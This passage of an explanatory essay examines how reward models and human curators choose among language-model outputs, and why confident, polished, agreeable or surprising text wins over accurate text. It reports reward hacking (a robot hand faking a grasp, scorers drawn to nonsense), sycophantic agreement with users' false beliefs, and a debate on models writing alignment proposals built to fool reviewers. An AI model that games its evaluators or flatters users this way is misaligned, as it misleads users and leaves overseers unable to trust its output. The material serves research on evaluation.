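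Their test is closer to a curator's problem than the gold-model experiments, because they checked each pick against the correct answer. On the school mathematics problems where the reward model's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 71.5%, accuracy with added caution peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% with 512 samples. On a set of hard reasoning tasks called BigBench-Hard, the reward model's accuracy peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7% with 512 samples. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer gave 22.9% at best and 22.1% with 512 samples. Combining the two gave 18.5% and 11.0%, so including the reward model's scores made the choices worse on these tasks.

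The small network was trained only on responses to the school mathematics problems, but what it learned about typical responses carried over to quite different tasks. However, the tests used only one language model, with 3 billion parameters, and questions with definite answers. Preferring the typical answer works better for arithmetic than for finding new ideas.

### Whether filtering is safer than training

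A reward model's scores can be used to filter a language model's outputs without changing the model, or to train it. Alignment researchers disagree about which is safer when the scores come from human approval, which is fallible and tends to favour an impressive-looking fabrication over an honest "I don't know".

Those who favour filtering argue that it benefits from a link between appeal and accuracy. In ordinary human writing, text that looks well reasoned is more likely to be coherent and consistent with the facts. Filtering picks from a base model's samples, which inherit some of this link. Training can break the link by making text more appealing without making it more accurate. In the bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.5, the most appealing of 1,000 samples has an average appeal of 3.24 and an average accuracy of 1.62. Training could raise the model's average appeal to 3.24 by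 changing only its style, which would leave its average accuracy at 0.

Their opponents point to a mathematical result. Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The distribution that best balances score and penalty is

$$P(x) \propto Q(x)\,e^{s(x)/\lambda}$$

where $Q(x)$ is the original probability of text $x$, $s(x)$ is its score and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. This takes the original model's texts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, which is also what filtering does. On this view neither method has a built-in advantage, and a comparison at equal scores depends on how score and true quality vary together.

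The result describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, but actual training may stop somewhere else. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows one way this happens. It defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs of outputs that the model ranks in the right order. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model ranks every output correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the model being trained gets almost no signal and improves extremely slowly.

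Training on a reward model's scores depends on the margins between them as well as their order. Researchers confirmed this by compressing a gold reward model's scores without changing their order. The compressed scorer ranked every pair correctly, yet training with it raised the gold score much more slowly than training with proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, some proxies worked better than the gold scores. With longer training, gains from a proxy level off sooner than gains from the gold scores and can reverse. A curator who only picks outputs needs the right order, but not the right margins. However, a scorer can rank most random pairs correctly and still be wrong about the few samples at the top of a large batch, which are the ones that best-of-n returns.

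Direct comparisons don't settle the dispute in favour of filtering. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores and found broadly similar gold scores. Reinforcement learning did a little worse at first, then reached a higher peak than best-of-n. Penalising divergence from the starting model worked like stopping early and didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence from that model, in nats, although they warn that this could depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues found the same scaling when they replaced best-of-n with the formula for $P(x)$ above. But they applied it by reweighting responses they had already generated, so they didn't test the training step, where the disputed damage would occur.

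OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, its model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, picking the best of 64 answers outperformed the reinforcement-learning version, and even picking the best of four significantly increased human preference. It adds that the best-of-64 system may have done better partly because it visited many more websites. OpenAI measured success by human preference, so the result doesn't show which system's answers were more often true.

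Filtering looks safer than training mainly because people do so little of it. Suppose there are a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one piece of nonsense that the scorer mistakenly rates 100,000. Someone picking the best of 100 random sentences has about one chance in 10,000 of ending up with the nonsense, whereas training a model to get high scores could lead it to produce the nonsense every time. With enough samples, filtering loses this protection, since a million random sentences would include the nonsense about 63% of the time. But few people have the computing power to go that far. Coste and colleagues needed roughly 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and that reached a divergence of only 8.4 nats from the original model.

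### How far the results apply to people

Some features of these experiments have close human counterparts. People are noisy scorers, as the low agreement between annotators shows, and they know some subjects better than others. The limit set by the amount of training data is harder to apply to people. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, a scorer that had learned from ten relevant comparisons could gain up to 2.47 standard deviations, almost as much as a perfect judge gains from a hundred samples. Most curators have learned more than ten comparisons' worth from years of reading. For someone picking from ten or twenty samples, the formula puts almost no limit on the gain, which depends instead on how good their judgment is.

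People also avoid the crudest failures. Nobody who knows the riddle would replace the answer "sponge" with "tornado", and the human readers in the summarization project marked down the summaries that ended in "pls halp". Reward models fail in these cases because selection has led them to text unlike anything in their training, but a person reading it can see at once that something is wrong.

People could more easily make some of the reward model's other mistakes. In a word problem from Yu and colleagues, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question is how much David's and Raymond's loads differ. One response sets up the equations in numbered steps and correctly works out that David does 100 pounds, but then halves David's figure instead of Sarah's and gets a difference of 50. The correct answer is 100. The reward model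 ranked this response first out of 1,000, but it dropped to 996th after the penalty for unfamiliar text. The response contains no gibberish, and a reader who follows the layout and skips the arithmetic could easily choose it too.

The design of the gold-model experiments hides this kind of error. Because the gold score stands in for human preference, it can fall only when the picks become less like what people prefer. If people prefer a wrong answer, a proxy that learns the same preference counts as a success. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it does not capture the additional overoptimization caused by a mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. One of their examples is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Someone who picked the most convincing of a hundred such recordings would be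 selecting the best illusion, and a gold score built from that person's preferences would keep rising.

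## Confident and polished text against accurate text

A reward model trained on people's preferences also learns any preference they have for wrong answers. Measuring that preference requires studies in which people judge model text by reading it and someone checks the same text more carefully. In most preference research, people compare answers from different models, so a more polished answer may simply come from a more capable model. A curator's samples all come from the same model, but these studies still show which features of a text people reward.

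### Confidence

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what people's overall ratings of a response reflect. Four language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked each response for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition, straying off topic and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same responses from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The team then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating.

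Refusing to answer lowered a response's rating most. Factual mistakes and misstatements of information in the request lowered it much less. Bad grammar and spelling had no measurable effect because nearly all the responses were fluent, which is also why a curator has little to gain from selecting outputs for fluency.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied confidence by adding a hidden instruction to each request. In one version they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and in another they told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 responses for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

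| Instruction to the model | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the confident responses, where the researchers counted the most. They reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious responses, but fewer than a tenth as many in the confident ones.

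The researchers' column is the weaker of the two. The 300 responses covered five styles, because the team also varied how complex the language was, so each percentage is based on about 60 responses and at most 15 errors. The researchers were checking their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a confident tone makes readers miss errors, but weaker evidence that asking for confidence produces more errors.

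Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between crowdworkers' ratings of how assertive a response sounded and its overall quality score. They could not tell whether sounding assertive raised the quality score or whether better answers came across as more assertive. The two can vary separately, since one model sounded less assertive than another at the same quality score.

A general impression can also affect judgments of accuracy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also rated them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the request. The researchers suspect that people form an early opinion of a response and then find errors to match. If so, a curator who already likes a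 sample will tend to check it less strictly.

### Length, formatting and vocabulary

The largest collections of human preferences come from chat arenas, websites where a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) used 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, to estimate how features of an answer's presentation relate to winning, after controlling for which model wrote it.

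Two features, bold text and varied vocabulary, were clearly associated with winning however the team set up the analysis. For each standard deviation of difference between the two answers, the odds of winning were 11% higher for the answer with more bold text and 17% higher for the one with more varied vocabulary. In an otherwise even contest, these figures mean winning about 53% and 54% of the time. Greater length was associated with 8% higher odds overall, but the figure was 45% among shorter answers and 6% among longer ones. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2023, when crowdworkers preferred longer responses until the responses became repetitive.

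The association with bold text was largest for questions about politics, law and health. This might be because readers often can't check answers on these subjects immediately. But the smaller subject groups have wide margins of error, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading much into the order of subjects.

Other studies differ on whether length or formatting matters more. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 votes, but lists and bold text had more weight than length when the analysis included all three. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large models trained on human preferences, found that length mattered more than formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues offer a likely reason for such conflicts. Longer answers usually contain more lists and bold text, so the weight each feature gets depends on what else the analysis includes. These data show that people tend to choose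 longer, more structured answers, but not which feature persuades them.

These votes don't show whether the winning answers were true. In a more direct test, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer answers and phrases such as "I am sure" raised people's trust even when the answers were less accurate.

### References and explanations

There is less evidence on references. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics, who did not know which chatbot had written each answer, judge answers from four chatbots over three rounds of questions. The academics tended to treat the number of references as a sign of credibility, without consistently checking whether the sources were real or relevant. They also rewarded length and often wanted more detail than the question had asked for. On a question about the rights of bus passengers, one chatbot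 wrote 1,551 words and another 386, but the researchers found that the longer answer was not correspondingly better.

In the last round, the questions were about things that do not exist. One asked what had changed in a new UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini, Google's chatbot, correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway, drawing on other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators objected to the list.

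The three evaluators belonged to the research team, and two colleagues interpreted their comments, so the study describes a pattern without measuring how common it is. The pattern also had exceptions. Evaluators sometimes gave low scores to answers with correct facts and credible sources, and for one answer about a train journey, their relevance scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

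Explanations can mislead in the same way as references. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) asked people to think aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT, and identified explanations, sources and inconsistencies as features likely to affect how far they relied on it. The materials for the controlled experiment that followed included 12 explanations that supported wrong answers. Only three of these contained contradictory statements, so looking for contradictions would not have exposed the errors in the other nine.

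### Agreement with the reader

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in human preferences. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset in which people had marked the more helpful response in each pair. A language model compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and the team estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

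The team then tested directly whether people prefer truth or agreement. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. The same language model wrote two replies to each prompt, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed convincingly. To make the agreeing reply more persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access chose between the two replies.

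The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise as false. The researchers graded difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave that each misconception was true. They also scored the replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The crowdworkers did not see the unexplained corrections. If people share some of this tendency, a curator is most likely to miss the truth when the true sample is brief and the false one gives arguments.

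Later work narrows the claim that people's preferences teach models to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied by dataset. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Much of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a reasonable preference for agreement when the user is right.

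People may be less objective about replies to their own views. Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers judge replies to somebody else's mistake, expecting this to make the judgments more reliable. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants talked to agreeable models themselves. These participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted the models more and saw them as less biased. A curator who asks a model to assess their own theory and keeps the best reply is in the same position.

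### Choosing among samples from one model

A direct test of curation would give a model a question with a known right answer, show one person several samples generated from that same prompt, and record which sample the person kept. Such tests appear to be scarce, and the closest studies each lack some part of this design.

The choice between two replies in Sharma and colleagues' study comes close, because one model wrote both and the researchers knew which was right. But they told the model to write one correct and one incorrect reply, and picked the incorrect one from 4,096 versions for its persuasiveness. Ordinary samples from the same prompt differ less, and the most appealing wrong sample in a batch of ten will usually be less polished than the one they picked. The temptation in the study is probably stronger than a typical curator faces, though it may be realistic for someone who draws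 a great many samples.

The team also prompted the language model to agree with the user, drew 4,096 samples for each misconception, and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of these picks were sycophantic, whereas an ideal picker that always preferred a truthful sample would have chosen a sycophantic one in only about 25% of cases. Across all the misconceptions, selecting with the reward model made the replies more truthful than the language model's unselected samples, but it missed much of the possible improvement.

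*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) tested how seeing several responses at once affected people's view of the system. It found no statistically significant effect on how trustworthy, reliable or human-like the system seemed. Participants did compare the responses, and treated agreement between them as a sign of reliability. Disagreement did not always lower people's opinion of the system. They welcomed it more when they had asked for advice, sometimes taking the variety as a sign of broad knowledge. The study measured perceptions, so it does not show whether seeing several responses helped anyone choose a correct one.

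The Compar:IA votes give indirect evidence about a curator who picks among samples from one model. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the association between bold text and winning was 29% per standard deviation when they ignored which model had written each answer, and 11% when they controlled for it. More than half of the association therefore came from differences between models, which do not arise in the curator's case. The remaining 11% is closer to that case, although Zilinskas and colleagues caution that it does not measure the effect of adding bold text to a given model's answer.

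### When people do pick the accurate text

Readers judge a text better when everything they need is on the page. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, gave 505 people a short introduction to fallacies, then asked them to rate the logic of comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation. Participants who saw no information about the author gave the fallacious comments an average of 2.40 out of 5, while sound comments averaged about 3.8 across the whole study. People who knew what to look for, and could find it in the text, separated good reasoning from bad fairly well.

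This ability weakened when a label said that a human had written the comments. Other participants who read the same comments with that label rated the fallacious ones 3.35 on average. With the label "written by AI", the average was 2.53, close to the result without a label. The labels barely affected ratings of the sound comments. Curators know that a model wrote the text, so they should be among the stricter readers. But unlike curators, the participants rated comments one at a time and had not sampled or chosen the text themselves. They were similarly confident in their ratings whether or not a comment contained a fallacy, so their confidence did not show how well they had judged.

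Factual claims are harder to judge than logic because checking them takes time. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers who looked for errors to use Wikipedia or Google, and paid them 60 pence for each pair of responses. Since the median pay was more than £13 an hour, a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking both responses for several kinds of error. Crowdworkers judging the same response agreed closely on whether it was a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers may therefore have as much to do with time and care as with expertise.

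Hosking and colleagues found that a simple step, having crowdworkers check for errors before rating overall quality, brought the ratings closer to the errors. Scores from crowdworkers who had just checked correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than scores from those who had not. The crowdworkers had reported these errors themselves, so checking made their scores more consistent with what they had noticed but could not reveal errors they had missed.

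General education seems to offer little protection. Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators were doctoral candidates and professors who study communication technology and knew the purpose of the experiment, but they still missed fabrications. Knowledge of the subject should help more, but the evidence on model text is sparse. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions by Samia Kabir and colleagues (2023), in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Programming answers are easier to check than most because people can run the code, but this did not prevent many bad choices.

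*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) found that 19 people who worked with or studied language models could tell human from machine text 87.6% of the time, across nine languages. Their preferences split evenly overall, but leaned strongly towards the machine text when they couldn't tell which was which. Readers who recognise a model's style can still prefer it, although the study did not measure whether the preferred texts were more accurate.

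### Polish as weak evidence of quality

Trusting a well-presented answer may be reasonable, because the link between presentation and accuracy in human writing may partly hold for models too. Researchers can test this by comparing chat arena rankings with models' scores on tests that have correct answers. If formatting only distracted voters, rankings adjusted for formatting should match those scores better than rankings based on raw votes.

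On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, the adjustment lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and dropped Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own rankings with seven benchmarks of ability. The raw ranking matched each one slightly better than the ranking adjusted for formatting, but the differences were all within the margin of error. On the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation for 38 models was 0.72 before the adjustment and 0.70 after it. *RSI Arena* found a similar result with ten models. The correlation between human ratings and progress on benchmarks was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it.

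These comparisons give no sign that votes are a better guide to ability when presentation is ignored. They don't show that presentation is itself a good guide either, since the votes also reflect content. The comparisons are also between different models, and training can improve a model's style and knowledge together. A curator chooses among samples from one model answering one question, so if the samples with more headings and bold text are more accurate, better training can't be the reason.

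Hosking and colleagues' data contain a small hint of such a link. They found factual errors in 18.6% of responses written with instructions to use technical language, and in 25.0% of those written in simple words. With about 60 responses in each group, that is a difference of only a few responses and could easily be chance. Crowdworkers reported almost the same error rate for both groups.

The influence of formatting also seems to vary with the length of the conversation. Most Compar:IA visitors voted after a single exchange, and for them bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning. For those who voted after two or more exchanges, the figure was 3%, while the association with varied vocabulary hardly changed. People who spend longer with an answer may be less impressed by how it looks. But visitors decided for themselves whether to continue, and those who did may have had different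 questions or a different attitude to begin with. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating the influence of presentation from that of quality will require an experiment that varies presentation but not content.

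## Surprising and insightful-seeming text against accurate text

A writer can remove the bold text from a passage or make its tone less confident without changing its claims, but usually can't make it less surprising, because the surprise comes from the claims. People find a claim surprising when it conflicts with what they already believe, and much of that is right. Curators who look for the sample that changes how they see a subject are therefore searching among claims that are less likely to be true.

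### What surprise does to the odds

Suppose a curator reads two claims that sound equally right, and that a true claim is three times as likely as a false one to sound this right to them. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly the impression counts as evidence. The curator would have given the first claim a probability of 0.5 before reading the passage, and the second, which is surprising, a probability of 0.05. These are the claims' priors. Bayes' rule combines them with the evidence by multiplying odds:

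$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before reading} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The first claim starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. The second, surprising claim starts at 1 to 19 and ends at 3 to 19, a probability of 0.14. To bring the surprising claim up to 0.75, the curator would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 57, and a well-written paragraph is rarely evidence that strong.

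A curator who selects for surprise favours claims that were unlikely to be true to begin with. Suppose true claims are three times as likely as false ones to sound right to the curator, and that every sample sounds equally right. If 80% of the samples make a claim with a prior probability of 0.5 and 20% make a claim with a prior of 0.05, a sample kept at random is true 63% of the time. Keeping the more surprising of two samples lowers this to 53%. Keeping the most surprising of five lowers it to 34%, and of ten to 20%. The curator's sense of what sounds right is as good as before, but it no longer affects the choice.

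The loss of accuracy from choosing surprising outputs depends on how much the curator knows. Someone new to biology may be surprised to learn that an octopus has three hearts. Experts already know most of the surprising truths in their field, so a claim that surprises them is more likely to be wrong. Beginners lose less accuracy by choosing what surprises them, but they are also worse at noticing when a surprising claim is absurd.

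### The feeling of insight

In the calculation, sounding right was weak but real evidence of accuracy. People can also attach a feeling of sudden understanding to a claim that did not cause it. In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues had 300 people read factual statements, some of them false, in which one word was scrambled, as if "lithium" were printed as "ithlium". Solving an anagram often brings a small "aha" moment. Participants rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statement was false. The effect was largest, at 0.63 standard deviations, when they reported an aha moment.

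The same group found the effect again in 2022 with statements about how the world works, such as the claim that people's core qualities are fixed. The first experiment had 3,000 participants. In a second, with 1,564, the effect appeared only when the aha moment came at the same time as the statement. A passage meets this condition if its last sentence both resolves a puzzle and states a thesis.

Other researchers have found that people who solve a puzzle with a feeling of insight are more often right than people who work the answer out step by step. This is a reason to trust the feeling for puzzles, where people can see that a solution fits all the pieces. But an explanation of why an empire fell can seem to fit everything because the passage mentions only the facts that suit it. Laukkonen and colleagues deliberately attached the feeling to unrelated statements, so their experiments show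 that it can mislead, but not how often it does so when the text itself produces it.

People can also find depth in sentences that have no clear meaning. In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked 280 students to rate the profundity of ten statements, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The statements came from websites that string buzzwords together at random, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The average rating was 2.6, and about a quarter of the students averaged 3 or more. Students who did better on a test of reflective thinking tended to give lower ratings (a correlation of about −0.3). In a later study in the paper, participants rated such statements as less profound than well-known inspirational quotations but more profound than plain facts about everyday life.

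The students rated how profound the statements were, and a person can call a sentence profound without believing it. The comparison with plain facts is more useful for curators, because someone who keeps the deepest-sounding of several samples will tend to pass over the plain, true one. None of the statements came from a language model, and language models write far more coherent text than a buzzword generator does. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with several model outputs from one prompt.

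### Surprise in published research

Researchers have repeated some published studies, which lets us check whether surprising findings hold up. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology experiments and found that more surprising original results were less likely to replicate, with a correlation of about −0.24. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran betting markets on 44 of those repeat studies and used the prices to estimate the probability that each hypothesis was true before anyone had tested it. The median was 9%. Psychologists therefore often test claims with a prior probability closer to the worked example's 0.05 than to its 0.5, and the significant results in journals come from those tests.

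Readers may favour findings that do not replicate. In *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More than Replicable Ones*, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) compared citations of papers from three projects that had repeated studies from psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is more interesting.

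The explanation is plausible, but the data do not test it directly, because citations measure attention and not how interesting a result is. The gap was also widest among the 21 papers from *Nature* and *Science*, of which 8 had failed to replicate, so a few famous papers could account for much of it. Wu Youyou and colleagues (2023) looked at more than 14,000 psychology papers and found no correlation between a paper's citations and its replicability. However, they used a machine-learning model to estimate replicability from each paper's text instead of repeating the studies, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier one. The link between surprise and failure to replicate is better supported than the link between fame and failure, though both concern claims written by people rather than language models.

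### Research ideas written by models

Several teams have had experts rate research ideas, which comes closest to what a curator does with a model. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 specialists in language technology to each write a proposal on a set topic, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write others. Seventy-nine specialists then reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale of 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ones. For feasibility they averaged 6.34 against 6.61, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

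The system generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic, and a model ranked them by comparing them in pairs. In a further version, the study's first author chose among the ideas by hand, which made the model's output more appealing to other experts. These hand-picked ideas had an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the machine-ranked ones and 4.68 for the proposals people wrote. The specialists who wrote those proposals, however, had ten days and a fixed topic, and probably did not give away their best ideas.

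*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, tested whether the ratings changed once the ideas were carried out. They recruited 43 specialists and randomly assigned them ideas, some written by people and some by the model. Each specialist spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed blind. The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. Experts had preferred the model's ideas before they were carried out, but afterwards the human ideas scored slightly higher, though this last difference was not statistically significant.

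*All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, by Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025), tested whether research documents written by language models were new. Gupta and Pruthi gave 50 of these documents to 13 experts and asked them to look for existing work that each one resembled, rather than rate how new it seemed. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24%) paraphrased earlier research or borrowed significantly from it, and Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the researchers who wrote the earlier papers. The documents did not credit their sources, and plagiarism-detection software missed the copying. Because the sample is small, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 37%.

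An idea that a reviewer has never met looks new whether the model invented it or took it from a paper the reviewer has not read. A copied idea can therefore be sound and only seem new. Choosing it would not mislead a curator about what is true, but it would embarrass one who presented it as a discovery. The execution study suggests that an idea can also look new because people who tried something similar found that it did not work and never wrote it up.

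### A counting argument against picking by looks

The hardest case is a proposal that nobody can try out in a hundred hours. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Alignment MVP* that researchers could build a modest system to help find better alignment techniques, instead of solving the whole problem first. If people can recognise good alignment proposals, possibly with help from trusted AI, then training on human feedback might be enough to build such a system. The forum discussion of the post, titled *A minimal viable product for alignment*, centred on whether people can recognise good proposals.

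John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected that optimising a system to write strategies that look promising to a reviewer also pushes it to write strategies that fool the reviewer. Another commenter illustrated the worry with hypothetical numbers. Of the $2^{10000}$ possible 10,000-bit texts, perhaps $2^{1000}$ are coherent English. Of these, perhaps $2^{200}$ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and perhaps $2^{100}$ are correct proposals that would work.

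On these figures, only one promising-looking proposal in $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, is right. Each bit of selection halves the number of remaining proposals, so finding a right one takes 100 more bits. Selecting for promising looks can't provide those bits, because all the proposals already look promising. They have to come from selecting on something that depends on whether a proposal is right.

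A person who reads samples could never provide that much selection. Picking the best of 100 samples gives 3.6 nats of selection pressure, only about 5 bits. But the commenter's figures count possible texts, and neither people nor language models sample those texts uniformly. The comment acknowledges this for honest researchers, who reach only a tiny part of the $2^{200}$ persuasive ideas, and most of that part lies within the $2^{100}$ correct ones. The relevant figure for a curator is the share of a given model's promising samples that are correct. If that share is one in 50, the curator needs another 5.6 bits of selection, and someone who could check 50 samples thoroughly would expect to find one correct sample.

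The argument also assumes that a text either looks promising or doesn't. In the earlier bell-curve model, where appeal and accuracy had a correlation of 0.5, choosing ever more appealing samples kept improving accuracy slightly. The commenter's conclusion holds once greater appeal no longer indicates greater accuracy, which may happen soon with proposals in a field where nobody has yet seen a success.

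### Replies from people who trust evaluation more

In the fullest reply, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the evaluation is short. But he thinks doing the work properly quickly becomes easier if the evaluation is long and equally well-informed critics point out the flaws. The commenter with the figures accepted part of this, and guessed that the number of persuasive proposals might shrink from $2^{300}$ in a quick training check to $2^{250}$ if Christiano thought for a day, $2^{200}$ for a month and $2^{150}$ for five years. On that guess, five years of thought would still leave about $10^{15}$ persuasive proposals for every right one. Neither side had data, so their disagreement rests on intuitions about how fast scrutiny works.

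Wentworth restated the case without the numbers, starting from the set of all possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would consider good alignment proposals. Requiring them to be good as well adds another complicated condition, and each such condition shrinks the set exponentially. Christiano answered that this applies just as well to human authors, and would imply that nearly all human work that looks good is persuasive but bad, which he called "kind of true and kind of not true". He also objected that the argument gives the same answer however clever the reviewer is. He thought it therefore missed what matters, because whether people can hand over alignment work depends on how well they can evaluate claims about alignment. Wentworth agreed that this was where they disagreed.

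Christiano is right that we can't tell how likely a given document is to be good just by counting documents. But his argument depends on long evaluation with informed critics, which is missing when a curator takes a few minutes to choose the most exciting of ten samples.

Wentworth also argued that people who write a proposal know how they arrived at it and can trust the process as well as the result, while readers of a model's output lack that knowledge. People can partly show their reasoning to others, and faking a whole line of thought is harder for them than faking a conclusion. He doubted that this protection would carry over to AI systems, whose thinking may be so unlike ours that they can more easily write plausible-looking reasoning than actually reason that way.

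Leike thought it unlikely that people can avoid ever accepting a bad proposal, but he was fairly optimistic about the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them. He thought missing good proposals matters much less than accepting bad ones, because a computer can always generate more. The same applies to someone choosing among language-model outputs, who can make up for overlooking half of the good samples by drawing twice as many, but ends up believing any bad samples they accept.

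The commenters also argued about whether cryptography supports the optimists. Christiano saw "basically no question" that recognising a good cryptosystem, a method for keeping messages secret or proving who sent them, is easier than inventing one, and he said the same of attacks. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, replied that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken about a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to tell good cryptosystems from bad ones, and that even now nobody has proved it secure. He thought philosophy was a closer comparison for alignment.

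Recent events support part of each position. The cryptographer Matthew Green reports in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that Anthropic's AI systems found new attacks, apparently with little detailed guidance from people. HAWK, a scheme that had a real chance of becoming a standard, very likely won't become one now. Experts had studied HAWK and still thought it promising, as Dai would expect. Once the attack was found, it evidently changed their minds quickly, which fits Christiano's view. In a surprising sample, a claim of a specific flaw is usually much easier for a curator to check than a claim that a design is sound.

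Wentworth returned to the dispute in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he says he cannot tell from a single biology paper whether its main result is right. He can look for signs of manipulated statistics or badly faked data, but the paper does not contain enough information for him to go further. He also says that if he researched an ordinary object in his house, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had not thought to look for. One reader answered that popular products mostly turn out to contain clever ideas he had not noticed when he looks into them. The reader also objected that the dispute is about whether checking something takes less work than making it, while Wentworth's examples mainly show that checking is hard.

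Another comment under the post concerns surprising samples more directly. Writers can stay within the part of a subject they understand, but people who check somebody else's work have to deal with whatever turns up. A curator who picks the most surprising of many samples is likely to pick the one furthest from what they understand, which is also the one they are least able to judge.

### When a surprising sample is worth choosing

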